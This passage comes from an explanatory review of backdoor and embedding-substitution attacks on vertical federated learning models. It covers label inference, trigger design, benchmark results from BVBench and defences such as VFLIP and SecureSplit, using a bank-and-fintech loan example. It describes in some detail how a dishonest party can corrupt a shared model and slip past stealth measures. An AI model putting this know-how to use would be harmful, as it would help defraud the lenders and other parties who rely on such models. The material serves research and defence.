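| Breast tissue images | 91.90% | 89.52% | 99.11% | 98.93% |
| Film reviews | 85.62% | 85.01% | 98.97% | 51.98% |

The paper calls the loss of accuracy negligible, which is fair for three of the datasets. On the breast tissue images, however, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points, which would probably matter to a hospital.

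Xuan and colleagues ran their main experiments on a single-layer top model, where gradient directions reveal the most about labels, and also tried deeper ones. *HASSLE* (He and Chang, 2025) argues that this way of finding records works much less well when the top model has more than one layer and the task has more than two classes.

### Making two classes overlap

BadVFL (Naseri et al.) puts its trigger in the raw data and involves two classes. The *source* class contains the records the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and the *target* class is the label the attacker wants the model to give them. In a loan model, the source class would be customers who defaulted, and the target class would be customers who repaid.

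The attacker alters some target-class records so that their embeddings resemble those of source-class records with the trigger. The active party correctly labels the altered records as target class, so the top model learns to associate these embeddings with that class. At inference, a source-class record with the trigger produces a similar embedding, and the top model predicts the target class.

The overlap also makes it harder for the model to tell the two classes apart when there is no trigger, so the first two conditions pull against each other. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy without an attack was 81%, the results were:

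| Share of the target class altered | ASR | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 81% |
| 5% | 72% | 80% |
| 10% | 85% | 77% |
| 50% | 93% | 70% |

These percentages are shares of the target class alone, which makes them look large beside the 1% in the previous experiment. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so 10% of one class is 1% of all training records. On Criteo, the advertising dataset, altering 10% of the target class gave an ASR of 79% and reduced accuracy from 71% to 67%.

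The attack worked better between classes that were already similar. When Naseri and colleagues altered 5% of the target class, the ASR was 84% for an attacker that chose dogs and cats, compared with 72% for a random choice of airplanes and cars. A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, has only two classes, so the attacker cannot choose a more similar pair. The position of the trigger also mattered. Placing it in the part of the image that most affected the attacker's own copy of the classifier gave an ASR of 85%, compared with 62% for random positions.

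The attacker must also decide when to stop inferring labels and start poisoning. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 85% with the best timing. It was 35% when the attacker switched very early, because the inferred labels were still poor, and 37% when it switched very late, because the top model had too little time to learn the trigger. Zhao and colleagues also found that timing matters, since embeddings carry little information about labels until the bottom model has begun to learn, while gradients are informative only near the beginning of training.

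The attacker also had more help than in the attack by Xuan and colleagues, because it started with labelled records from outside the training data (40 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for Criteo).

### Influencing an unseen top model

A passive party can't inspect the top model to see which numbers in its embedding matter most. In VILLAIN, an attack by Bai and colleagues, it instead chooses numbers that vary a great deal between records and adds a trigger in proportion to their normal variation. A change of 0.5 is easier to hide in a number that usually ranges from −3 to 3 than in one that stays close to 0.1.

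The attacker also varies the trigger slightly during training so that the top model learns the general pattern instead of one exact copy. Before poisoning begins, the attacker speeds up its bottom model's training to gain influence, much as in the active label inference attack.

To find target-class records, the attacker needs one known example. It sends that example's embedding in place of another record's. The gradient stays small if both records have the same label, because the prediction is still about right, but grows if the labels differ, because the prediction is then usually wrong.

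Bai and colleagues compared this method with three other ways of inferring labels, using the same kind of trigger each time. *Precision* is the share of the attacker's selected records that belonged to the target class.

| How the attacker selected records | CIFAR-10, precision | CIFAR-10, ASR | Give Me Some Credit, precision | Give Me Some Credit, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the top model | 18.96% | 16.93% | 55.78% | 17.87% |
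| Passive model completion | 68.12% | 78.99% | 77.66% | 100% |
| Active model completion | 76.35% | 84.96% | 77.52% | 100% |
| Exchanging embeddings (VILLAIN) | 96.08% | 98.68% | 95.18% | 100% |

The results fit the formula for mistaken labels. On the credit data, the trigger was almost useless at a label precision of 56%, which is close to random guessing between two classes, but it worked every time at 78%. An attacker on a yes-or-no task may therefore need only moderately accurate labels. The credit model's accuracy on normal records fell from 78.91% to 78.37%.

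The form of the trigger also mattered. With VILLAIN's labels on CIFAR-10, a short fixed pattern that overwrote part of the embedding reached only 23.66%, compared with 98.68% for VILLAIN's own trigger. The triggers differed in shape, size and random variation, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the gap.

VILLAIN's proportionate trigger is also one of the few attempts to meet the third condition. Zhao and colleagues list an explicit limit on the trigger for only two of the designs they compared, VILLAIN and BackSplitVFL. Naseri and colleagues limit how much their attacker changes the raw data, but a small change in the data can cause a large change in the embedding.

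As with dominating inputs, more parties make the attack harder. On CIFAR-10, VILLAIN's attack success rate was still 98.57% with four parties but fell to 65.59% with eight and 23.57% with sixteen. On the credit data, it fell to 66.17% with six.

### Adapting the trigger to the model

When the trigger stays fixed throughout training, only the top model adapts to it. Two later designs also adjust the attacker's embedding to suit the top model.

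*Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Zhao et al., 2022) describes a three-phase attack called HijackVFL. If the attacker knows some records from the target class, it adds the same random pattern to their embeddings during training so that the top model associates the pattern with the class. After training, it searches for an embedding that strongly produces the target class, and includes the pattern in the search. At inference, it sends that embedding in place of the one it wants to falsify.

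The attacker judges each candidate in the search using the top model's scores if it can see them. Otherwise, it trains a surrogate on labelled records. In one version, the attacker sees the scores but knows no target-class records, so it skips the poisoning phase. Zhao and colleagues include this version in their comparison of backdoor attacks, but it plants no backdoor and is closer to Pang and colleagues' search for dominating inputs.

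In HASSLE, the attacker fits an embedding to the target class during training. In every round, it sends this embedding in place of those of target-class records, then uses the returned gradients to improve it. The top model learns to associate the embedding with the target class, and the embedding becomes better at producing that class. Using the same embedding for different customers could expose the attacker. To address this risk in VILLAIN, Bai and colleagues had their attacker vary the embeddings it swaps in.

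He and Chang argue that earlier attacks began too late and marked too many of the wrong records. Their attacker must know the number of classes and one target-class record, and it infers labels during the first pass through the data. At that stage, an untrained model with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1. The error for the true class is then 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and the error for each other class is 0.1. The true class therefore has by far the largest effect on the gradient's direction, and records with the same label have similar gradients.

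Before joint training starts, the attacker trains its bottom model with *self-supervised learning*, which finds patterns in data without labels. This also makes the top model rely more on the attacker's embeddings. The bank would have trouble objecting, since an honest supplier might do the same to improve its service.

In two-party tests, HASSLE's label inference made no false selections. The attack success rate was above 99% on four datasets, which included image and tabular data, and 85% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

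### Attackers who cooperate

When many parties take part, attackers can make up for their small individual shares by working together. Naseri and colleagues describe a version of their attack in which several passive parties vote on the labels and each adds its own piece of the trigger.

In *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025) develop this idea for networks of devices, such as sensors or drones, some of which an attacker controls. Each compromised device shares its data with the other compromised devices it can reach, then uses the combined data and a few labelled records to train its own model to recognise the target class. The devices select the records to poison by majority vote. They either divide one large trigger among themselves or each add a smaller one.

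The devices infer labels without using the server's gradients, so the server can't prevent this by adding noise to the gradients. On five image datasets, Lee and colleagues report a 30% higher success rate than two earlier attacks, with similar accuracy on the main task. The attack became stronger as more of the captured devices could communicate with one another.

Cooperation between attackers may also increase the damage to normal predictions. In the mathematical analysis, poisoning keeps training from fully converging, and the remaining gap grows with the disturbance the attackers cause. Better connections between attackers increase this disturbance.

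In the bank's case, the fintech firm has nobody to cooperate with, because the only other party is the bank. It also doesn't need a partner, because with two parties its share of the input is already large.

### The "triggerless" attack

*Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that, in its basic form, does not alter training. The attacker follows the protocol and saves its own embeddings. It then sorts them into classes using at least one labelled record per class, and calculates a typical embedding for the target class. At inference, it replaces its real embedding with this typical one, enlarged to outweigh the other parties' embeddings and with some noise added so that the false embeddings are not all identical.

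Suppose the embedding of a typical customer who repaid contributes 2.5 to the total in the worked example. If the fintech firm sends that embedding for the applicant whose contribution from the bank is −3, the total is −0.5 and the bank still refuses. If the firm doubles the embedding, the total is 2 and the probability is 0.88. A typical embedding can change a close decision, but the firm has to scale it up to outweigh strong evidence from the bank.

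Liu, Lou and colleagues report attack success rates between 85% and 94% on four image datasets with four passive parties, and 100% on Criteo with three. The active party in their experiments had no features of its own. With only one passive party, the attacker therefore supplied the top model's entire input, and the attack succeeded every time on the two datasets tested. An active party with its own features, such as a bank with account data, would be harder to mislead.

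The Criteo result is weak evidence for a different reason. All three trigger-based attacks in the comparison also scored about 99.9% there. In those runs, the model correctly classified more than 99% of target-class records in training, but its overall accuracy was only about 77.5%. If it behaved similarly on new records, nearly all its mistakes came from assigning records of the other class to the target class. It would then have assigned many of the attacked records to the target class even without the attack.

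On the image datasets, the trigger-based attacks scored below 12%. The comparison included VILLAIN, whose label inference succeeded only about 21% of the time on CIFAR-10, although Bai and colleagues had reported a precision of 91% with four parties. A trigger planted with such poor labels would probably fail, so the comparison is better evidence about label inference than about whether triggers are useful.

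This attack is a backdoor if the term describes the effect, since the model gives normal answers until the attacker asks for a particular one. But it doesn't fit the definition used by Zhao and colleagues, a hidden link that the attacker plants by manipulating training, because no one plants such a link. Liu, Lou and colleagues write that the model's decision boundaries are identical to those from honest training.

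One way to tell a backdoor from a typical embedding is to train the model twice, once with the attacker and once with an honest party that holds the same data, and send the same false embedding to both models. A backdoor would work reliably only in the model trained with the attacker. The typical embedding would work equally well in both, because the attacker who uses it trains honestly. This attack is therefore better described as a substitution, in which the firm presents one customer as another. It belongs with VeFIT, which also begins only after deployment.

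The bank might weaken a planted link by retraining the top model on clean data, if it could find enough. Retraining wouldn't stop a substitution, because any accurate model has to respond to embeddings that are typical of customers who repaid. An attacker who plans to substitute embeddings also has a reason to train its bottom model well, since embeddings that separate the classes clearly make better substitutes. The bank would rate such an attacker highly if it judged its partner by how much it improved the predictions.

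## How the attacks fare under realistic conditions

Nearly all the success rates in the previous section come from researchers testing their own attacks on datasets and networks they chose. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong published BVBench, a benchmark that compares nine of the attacks under one configuration. They concluded that most attacks are "far less practical than previously reported". Their results support this for some attacks and datasets, but much less for yes-or-no decisions like those a bank makes.

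The nine attacks include VILLAIN, HijackVFL and both attacks called BadVFL. BackSplitVFL, LMP and PMP write the trigger into the embedding, as VILLAIN does, while LFBA and BAEVFL put it in the attacker's own data. In the original papers, the top models had one to four layers and the learning rates differed by up to a factor of 100. Zhao and colleagues found that even small differences of this kind could change which attack looked best. BVBench tests every attack on a two-layer top model with the same training procedure.

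### Why half a photograph is a poor partner

The original tests of all nine attacks used CIFAR-10, usually by cutting each photograph in two and giving each party a half. Both halves of a cat photograph show parts of the same cat, so they have much more in common than a bank's record of someone's income and a fintech firm's record of their online purchases.

Wu, Hou and He (2023), in *VertiBench*, a benchmark for ordinary VFL training, break a prediction down into what each party adds to it. For the bank and the fintech firm:

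log P(y | both) = log P(y) + log [ P(y | bank) / P(y) ] + log [ P(y | both) / P(y | bank) ]

The last term is the fintech firm's contribution once the bank's data are known. Suppose 70% of all customers repay, the bank's data raise the probability for one customer to 80%, and the firm's data raise it to 96%. The last ratio is 0.96/0.80 = 1.2, and its natural logarithm is 0.18. If the firm's data repeated the bank's, the ratio would be 1 and the term would be zero. When a photograph is split between two parties, the second half's term is often closer to zero because the half repeats much of what the first half shows.

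*VertiBench* reports that features correlate strongly across parties when columns are divided equally, as in most experiments, but only weakly in the existing real datasets. The researchers also shuffled the columns of Vehicle, a real two-party dataset, and their algorithm recovered the real division exactly by searching for the one with the least correlation between parties.

Strong correlation between the parties' features could help or hinder an attacker. If each party holds half of a cat image, the attacker can easily guess the label from its half, but the honest party's half is also informative, so the top model relies less on the attacker's embedding.

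Real partners may also hold very different amounts of data. In their study of WikiDBs, Wu and colleagues found that in 66% of potential pairs, one database had fewer than half as many columns as the other. They cite *VertiBench* in support, although *VertiBench* describes the existing real datasets as mostly balanced. Wu and colleagues count columns, while *VertiBench* weighs them by how much they help the prediction, and by that measure a party with few columns can matter more than one with many.

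BVBench therefore adds five datasets whose features came from separate sources to begin with:

| Dataset | Contents | Parties | Classes | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Satellite images | 16 | 4 | 3,927 |
| KUHAR | Motion-sensor readings of human activities | 2 | 18 | 20,750 |
| PTB-XL | Heart recordings and patient data | 3 | 5 | 16,244 |
| Vehicle | Sensor readings of passing vehicles | 2 | 3 | 78,823 |
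| NUS-WIDE | Features of web images and their text | 5 | 2 | 269,648 |

This Vehicle dataset differs from the vehicle outlines that Pang and colleagues used. None of the five datasets contains financial records, and the "parties" are mostly sensors or types of data, not firms with something to gain. Researchers have little choice, because privacy concerns leave few real VFL datasets open to the public, according to *MARS-VFL* (2025), the benchmark from which BVBench takes KUHAR and PTB-XL.

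### Does the attacker know the task?

Apart from their tests, Zhao and colleagues argue that none of the existing attacks is feasible as its designers specified it. They reason as follows:

1. The active party has no obligation to tell passive parties about the task, so an attacker is unlikely to know what the classes mean or even how many there are.
2. Every existing attack requires labels or other knowledge of the task.
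3. Therefore, a realistic attacker can't carry out any of them.

The second premise holds up well. The attacks in the previous section all require at least one labelled record or, in one version of HijackVFL, the top model's scores. BackSplitVFL and LMP need several records from the target class. *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning*, which concerns models of networks such as social graphs, presents an attack outside the nine. It is designed for cases where the labels are inaccessible, but it still needs four records from the target class.

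The first premise is weaker, because a bank that is allowed to withhold the task will not always succeed in hiding it. A fintech firm that negotiates a contract to support credit scoring knows the purpose, and can guess that there are two classes and what they mean. The parties also have to agree on payment before training starts, and a supplier probably could not price the service without learning roughly what it was for. In the paper's opening example, a wearable-device company manipulates an insurer's model so that an ineligible applicant gets cover. The company could hardly plan this without knowing that it was working for an insurer.

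The law may also require disclosure of the purpose. Wu and colleagues mention that Singapore's data protection act bars clinics from sharing identifiable medical data for research without consent, which a clinic can't easily ask for without knowing what the research is for.

A firm that knows the model is for credit scoring still doesn't know which customers repaid, but it may need only one example, which an employee who borrowed from the bank and repaid could provide. The knowledge that Zhao and colleagues call inaccessible therefore seems fairly easy to get for credit scoring. Their premise is more convincing when a supplier sells the same data to many clients through an intermediary, or when the classes are internal categories, such as eighteen customer segments with code numbers. They offer no evidence about how often real partners know the task.

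They outline another route for an attacker who truly knows nothing. The attacker would sort the training records into clusters, plant a different trigger for each, and find out what each trigger does once the model is in use. For the last step, the attacker must see some response, which the bank can prevent. Zhao and colleagues also found that planting some of the triggers together made them much less effective. None of the nine attacks was designed to work this way.

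The results below don't depend on this dispute, because BVBench largely keeps each attack's original assumptions, including the labels it needs.

### What counts as a success

BVBench measures the attack success rate separately for each true class and then averages over the *C* classes:

ASR = (1/C) × Σ (share of each class's records that the model assigns to the target class)

The average weights rare and common classes equally. It also includes records that already belong to the target class, so a trigger that has no effect still scores above zero.

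Suppose a bank's model correctly classifies 95% of customers who repay and 60% of those who don't. If the attacker's target is "repaid", a trigger that has no effect scores (95 + 40) / 2 = 67.5%. If the target is "not repaid", it scores (5 + 60) / 2 = 32.5%. The average over both targets is 50% for any two-class model, however accurate, because the model assigns each record to exactly one class. With *C* classes, it is 1/*C*.

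BVBench's main results are averages over target classes, so the baseline for each dataset is 1/*C*. The first row of the table and the rescaling in the last row are calculations from the published figures.

| Attack success rate (%) | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger with no effect | 10.00 | 25.00 | 5.56 | 20.00 | 33.33 | 50.00 |
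| BackSplitVFL | 88.04 | 100.00 | 72.11 | 98.84 | 87.61 | 82.04 |
| LMP | 92.04 | 69.35 | 36.36 | 58.30 | 96.19 | 99.97 |
| PMP | 49.59 | 29.84 | 42.46 | 32.89 | 90.60 | 94.30 |
| LFBA | 26.33 | 21.08 | 7.86 | 78.37 | 95.06 | 98.36 |
| BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues) | 57.19 | 26.23 | 6.76 | 73.60 | 93.27 | 99.15 |
| HijackVFL | 64.12 | 38.93 | 7.82 | 28.75 | 89.56 | 96.30 |
| BAEVFL | 68.11 | 27.52 | 5.56 | 27.85 | 33.33 | 69.95 |
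| VILLAIN | 9.99 | 15.10 | 0.04 | 26.34 | 40.87 | 55.27 |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | 15.49 | 7.92 | 5.31 | 20.38 | 36.64 | 49.86 |
| Average of the nine, with no effect as 0 and full control as 100 | 47 | 16 | 16 | 37 | 61 | 66 |

VILLAIN's trigger had no net effect on CIFAR-10, where it scored 9.99%, and its 55.27% on NUS-WIDE is only about five points above the baseline. Naseri and colleagues' BadVFL never scored more than six points above the baseline. On the five natural datasets, 16 of the 45 results were below the baseline or less than five points above it.

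At the other extreme, the same six attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on Vehicle and NUS-WIDE, the datasets with the fewest classes and the most records. After rescaling, the average attack did better on them than on CIFAR-10, so testing on images split between parties doesn't always overstate how strong attacks are. A loan model would also use tabular data to choose between two answers, and these results give little reason to think it would be safe.

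Zhao and colleagues stress that no attack did consistently well, noting that the success rate of Xuan and colleagues' attack varied by 92 percentage points between datasets. But BackSplitVFL's success rate never fell below 72%. BackSplitVFL and LMP had the highest average success rates on the natural datasets. Both start with several records known to belong to the target class, so their advantage may come partly from better labels.

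### Damage to ordinary predictions

A backdoor is also supposed to leave normal predictions intact. BVBench measures this with a score it calls "main task accuracy", which is actually a macro-averaged F1 score. For each class, F1 combines the share of the class's records that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. The benchmark averages the classes equally, so a model that ignored a rare class would score poorly even if most of its predictions were correct.

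| Main-task score | No attack | BackSplitVFL | LMP | Lowest under any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.47 | 76.38 | 76.12 | 71.53 (VILLAIN) |
| Satellite | 66.76 | 57.24 | 65.69 | 53.37 (BadVFL, Naseri and colleagues) |
| KUHAR | 62.93 | 60.62 | 60.37 | 12.43 (VILLAIN) |
| PTB-XL | 43.93 | 40.35 | 42.73 | 26.15 (VILLAIN) |
| Vehicle | 83.45 | 83.57 | 83.71 | 83.57 (BackSplitVFL) |
| NUS-WIDE | 78.42 | 78.08 | 78.69 | 78.00 (BadVFL, Xuan and colleagues) |

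VILLAIN lowered the KUHAR model's performance by fifty points, making it almost useless, and any bank would notice such a drop. BackSplitVFL succeeded every time on Satellite but lowered performance by nearly ten points. LMP never lowered performance by more than three points, and on Vehicle and NUS-WIDE no attack lowered it by even half a point. The attacks were hardest to notice from the model's performance on the datasets where they worked best.

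### Class balance, labels and chance

When Zhao and colleagues repeated the attacks on Satellite with each class as the target, almost all worked best with the most common class. Part of this difference may come from how they count successes. A model tends to predict common classes more often, so even a trigger that does nothing scores higher when it targets one, as in the loan example (67.5% versus 32.5%). The most common class had a larger advantage when one attacker planted triggers for all the classes at once. BackSplitVFL then succeeded every time with that class and never with the others, although it had reached 100% on each class when targeting them separately.

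Most borrowers repay, so a fintech firm trying to get an applicant approved would be targeting the common class, which might be easier than getting a rival's customers refused.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on LFBA, which infers most of its labels, by controlling the quality of those labels. On Vehicle, lowering label quality by 20% could reduce the success rate by more than 25%. On Satellite, the attack failed even with perfect labels. LFBA's own label inference worked well on Vehicle but failed on Satellite and PTB-XL. LFBA still succeeded 78% of the time on PTB-XL in the main results, so poor labels don't always prevent an attack, but Zhao and colleagues don't explain why.

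The attacks' success also depends on chance. In one run on Vehicle, BAEVFL's success rate fell from 100% to 0% within two epochs (passes through the training data) and returned to 100% two epochs later. Changing the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the data, also changed the results.

BAEVFL's trigger may push every record into one class that the attacker can't choose. This would explain why its average success rates on Vehicle and KUHAR match the baseline to two decimal places. On Vehicle, for example, the attack would succeed completely for one target class and fail completely for the other two, for an average of 33.33%. A trigger that the model ignored would give the same average, but it wouldn't explain the jumps between 0% and 100%, whereas a favoured class that changed during training would.

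An attacker in this position can't time the end of training to suit its attack, because the bank decides when to stop. It also can't easily check whether its backdoor works, since it doesn't have the top model. The main comparison gives one figure for each attack and dataset, without a range across seeds, so differences of a few points between attacks may be due to chance.

### The attacker's share and its allies

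If all embeddings have the same length, each party supplies 50% of the top model's input when there are two parties and 6.25% when there are sixteen. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on the Satellite dataset, the number of parties strongly affected the attacks' success rates. For every number of parties tested, triggers written into the embedding worked better than triggers in the data. They suggest that this is because a bottom model weakens a trigger in the data before it reaches the top model.

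The best attacks worked even when the attacker supplied only a small share of the top model's input. The Satellite figures in the main table come from the version with sixteen parties, in which BackSplitVFL succeeded every time and LMP 69% of the time. A bank that recruits more suppliers reduces each one's share of the input, but it can't count on this for protection, because a party with a sixteenth of the positions can still fill them with very large numbers.

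With more suppliers, there may also be more than one attacker. On NUS-WIDE, Zhao and colleagues found that two attackers with the same target did substantially better than one, while two with different targets interfered with each other. NUS-WIDE has only two classes, so attackers with different targets push the prediction in opposite directions. In the worked example, one might add 4 to the total and the other subtract 4, leaving the bank's decision unchanged. With ten classes, two attackers might interfere with each other less.

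### How effective attacks stand out

The third requirement for a backdoor is that the active party notices nothing unusual. Earlier papers mostly defined this loosely or not at all. Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers should judge it by what the defender can see, which in VFL is the embeddings.

Their measure uses only the largest number in an embedding, ignoring its sign. Let *F* be the share of the party's training embeddings whose largest number is no bigger than this one. The stealthiness score is

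S = min( 1, 2(1 − F) )

An embedding at or below the median scores 1, one at the 90th percentile scores 0.2, and one at the 99th scores 0.02. About half of honest embeddings score 1 and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a party whose embeddings kept scoring close to 0 would stand out.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated how often the score ranks a random false embedding as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The result was close to 1 for effective attacks and between 0.6 and 0.7 for attacks with success rates below 20%. The bank could use this test on new applicants, whose labels it doesn't have, because comparing each embedding with all the training embeddings ranked attacks almost the same way as comparing it only with those of the same class (a correlation of 0.98).

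BackSplitVFL was easy to detect even though it limits its trigger. It keeps the false embedding within the largest values seen in clean embeddings, but those values are rare. If one customer in 10,000 has an embedding that reaches 9 and nearly everyone else stays below 3, the limit allows the attacker to send 9 every time.

This finding is strong for the nine existing attacks but a weaker guide to future ones, because the designers of the nine didn't know about the measure. An attacker can calculate the same score from its own embeddings and adjust its trigger until the score looks normal. The measure also depends only on the largest number, so an attacker could try to spread its change over the 100 numbers in each of BVBench's tabular embeddings. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether an attack can be both effective and hard to spot. *Silent Poisoning*, by Li, Ma and colleagues, presents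 a newer attack as stealthy, but BVBench didn't test it.

### How far to trust the benchmark

BVBench is a preprint, and a short search in October 2026 turned up no published reply from the designers of the attacks it criticises.

The results are most doubtful for the attacks that did worst. More than half of the attacks and defences had no official code, so Zhao and colleagues had to rebuild many of them. When a rebuilt version didn't match the published results, they contacted the original researchers, but they don't report the outcome. VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 98.68% in its own paper and 9.99% in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The original tests used a different bottom model, a deeper top model and a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Either a faulty reconstruction or a fragile attack could explain the gap. Liu, Lou and colleagues also found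 that VILLAIN's label inference worked poorly on CIFAR-10, which is some independent evidence that the attack is fragile.

Zhao and colleagues took settings from the original papers or chose them on CIFAR-10, then used them unchanged on heart recordings and motion sensors. This makes the comparison fair but may understate what a determined attacker could do. A real attacker would try to adapt the settings, although it would have little feedback to guide it. Low success rates are therefore weaker evidence than high ones, such as 99%, because a failed attack may only have needed different settings.

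The benchmark also covers only neural networks that assign each record to one class. Its results don't apply to tree-based systems such as SecureBoost, and they don't cover attacks that begin after honest training.

All these results come from experiments on research datasets, and none shows an attack on a deployed system. Wu and colleagues warn of attacks on "real-world VFL applications" in their survey but don't name a case. This is only slightly reassuring, because few systems are in use, and a bank that received false embeddings might take them for a fault or never notice them.

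The same survey suggests that designers of VFL systems have paid little attention to the problem. All 23 methods it compares address the privacy of the parties' data, but only six address the security of the model, and at least five of those six come from papers that present attacks.

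## Screening embeddings for signs of tampering

The bank receives every party's embeddings, so it may notice if the fintech firm's embedding for an applicant is unusually large or doesn't fit the bank's own data about that person.

Zhao and colleagues sort defences by three aims. *Mitigation* weakens an attack during training, so that the top model doesn't learn the trigger properly. *Detection* picks out false embeddings. *Recovery* restores the prediction that an honest embedding would have produced.

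A defence can block the prediction an attacker wants without restoring the correct one. Suppose the bank sorts loans into repaid on time, repaid late and never repaid, and the firm uses a trigger to get "repaid on time" for an applicant who will never repay. If a defence changes the prediction to "repaid late", the attack has failed, but the prediction is still wrong. With only two classes, blocking the attacker's choice leaves the other class, which is correct for any applicant the firm had a reason to misrepresent.

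### Limiting what an embedding can do

The simplest defences adjust embeddings without checking whether they are false. Clipping caps the firm's contribution, as in the earlier example where the bank kept each number between −1 and 1. Normalising rescales the embeddings, for instance to the same length. If that length is 1, both (10, 10) and (0.5, 0.5) become (0.71, 0.71) and contribute 1.41, so the firm gains nothing by scaling an embedding up. But the firm can still change an embedding's direction, for example by sending (0.71, 0.71) for an applicant whose genuine embedding is (−0.71, −0.71), which raises the total by 2.83.

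Dropping means setting parts of the embeddings to zero during training, so that the top model relies less on any one part. If the bank sometimes drops the firm's whole embedding, training also prepares the bank's own weights to work without it.

The bank can also add noise to the gradients it returns, or prune them by setting the smallest values to zero. Both measures make it harder for the firm to learn who repaid and to adapt its embeddings to the top model. They offer little protection against a firm that already knows enough labels and writes a fixed trigger into its embeddings, because the bank still trains the top model on the true errors.

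### Comparing the parties with one another

Cho, Han and colleagues (2024), in *VFLIP*, use the relationship between the parties' embeddings. After joint training, the bank trains another network to reconstruct one party's embedding from the others', using embeddings saved from the last pass through the training data. When a new case arrives, the defence works as follows:

1. The network predicts each party's embedding from every other party's, one at a time.
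2. If the embedding a party sent is too far from a prediction, that counts as one vote against it.
3. The bank removes any embedding with votes from more than half the total number of parties.
4. The network rebuilds all the embeddings from those that remain, and the top model uses the rebuilt versions.

The method relies on a passive party being limited to clean-label attacks, so in training the firm's trigger appears beside bank data typical of customers who repaid. At inference, the firm adds the trigger for an applicant whose bank data look bad, a combination the network hasn't seen. Suppose the bank's data contribute −3, and the network predicts that the firm's embedding will contribute about 0. If the firm sends an embedding that contributes 4, the total rises to 1. The bank then replaces that embedding with the predicted one, which brings the total back to about −3.

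Cho and colleagues report that VFLIP reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 7.57% in tests on five datasets. They assume that attackers make up less than half of the parties. A two-party system with one attacker breaks this assumption, and the published voting rule can't work in it because removing an embedding takes two votes and only one other party can vote. With four parties, all three other parties must vote for removal.

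The bank knows that it isn't the attacker, so it could change the rule and treat any mismatch as evidence against the firm. Researchers who have tested VFLIP with two parties presumably did something similar. But the overlap between the parties' data limits how accurate the reconstruction can be. If the network could accurately predict the firm's embedding from the bank's, the bank would have little reason to pay the firm for it.

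VFLMonitor (2025) compares predictions instead of embeddings. According to Zhao and colleagues, it uses the *k* most likely classes based on each party's data, and the choice of *k* strongly affects both the share of attacks it catches and the share of honest cases it flags. The right value varies between datasets, and the bank can't tune it without examples of attacks. In a yes-or-no task, *k* has to be 1, because the top two classes would include both answers. Any disagreement between the bank's data and the firm's could then look suspicious.

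### Removing suspicious records from training

During training, the bank can also use the labels. *ProtoGuard-SL* (Shui, Jin and colleagues, 2026) computes a *prototype* for each class by taking the median of each coordinate across that class's embeddings. It then measures how closely each embedding's direction matches that of every prototype, on a scale from −1 to 1, and compares the resulting profile with the typical profile for the embedding's class.

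Suppose customers who repaid typically score 0.9 against the "repaid" prototype and −0.2 against the other prototype. A customer with scores of 0.85 and −0.1 deviates by 0.11. A customer with a trigger might score 0.4 and 0.3, a deviation of 0.71. The bank ranks the customers in each class by deviation and leaves those with the largest deviations out of training.

A setting called α determines how many it leaves out. By the published formula, the filter removes roughly a share α of every class, whether or not anyone is attacking. The default is 0.5, so an honest firm would see about half its training embeddings discarded. On CIFAR-10, with one attacker among four parties using VILLAIN, the results were:

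| α (approximate share of each class removed) | Main-task accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 82% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 9% |

The sudden improvement between 0.3 and 0.5 probably occurs because removing only 30% of the target class leaves many poisoned records behind. The attacker poisoned 5% of the data. If this means 5% of all training records, all from the target class, then half of that class carried the trigger, because CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes. A real bank doesn't know how many records the firm has poisoned, so it can't know how many to remove.

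Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SecureSplit*, distinguish their setting, split learning, from VFL, but it has the same division of roles: the parties hold different features, and a server holds the labels and the top model. Their filter compresses the joined embeddings to two dimensions, keeping similar records close together, then expands them again in a way that exaggerates small differences. It finds the median point and the radius *R* around it that contains half the records. To avoid discarding too many honest records, it enlarges the radius to

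R × ( 1 + 1 / (1.5 + σ) )

where σ measures how spread out the records are. With σ = 0.5, the radius grows by half. A wider spread may indicate an attack, so the radius then grows less.

The premise is that most training embeddings are honest, which is plausible because an attacker who poisons many records is easier to notice. When VILLAIN poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 records, SecureSplit reduced the ASR from 76% to 6%, while VFLIP reduced it to 17%. Dou and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the filter and searches for the largest trigger that stays inside the radius. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 8% when one of four parties was an attacker and 14% when three of eight were. The search changed only the trigger's size, so an attacker who also changed its shape might do better.

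SecureSplit uses one central point for all classes. Most borrowers repay, so in a loan model that point would lie nearer to the embeddings of borrowers who repaid, and the filter might remove many of the defaulters' embeddings, which the bank most needs to learn from. The published tests can't rule this out, because they used image datasets with classes of roughly equal size.

Both filters need independent testing. Zhihao Dou worked on both, and Zhao and colleagues did not include either in their comparison of defences. Both papers also report accuracy of about 85% on CIFAR-10 with fully connected networks, while BVBench's undefended model scored 76% with a convolutional network, a type usually better suited to photographs. This gap is surprising, though differences in training and scoring might explain some of it. Both filters act only during training, so neither would stop VeFIT, which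 begins after deployment.

### Eight defences in one benchmark

BVBench includes VFLIP, VFLMonitor, four of the general measures described above and two other defences designed for VFL. *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes UBD, which fine-tunes the top model to weaken an attack on a single target class. *General Test-Time Backdoor Detection in Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes GBD, which checks for backdoors while the model is in use.

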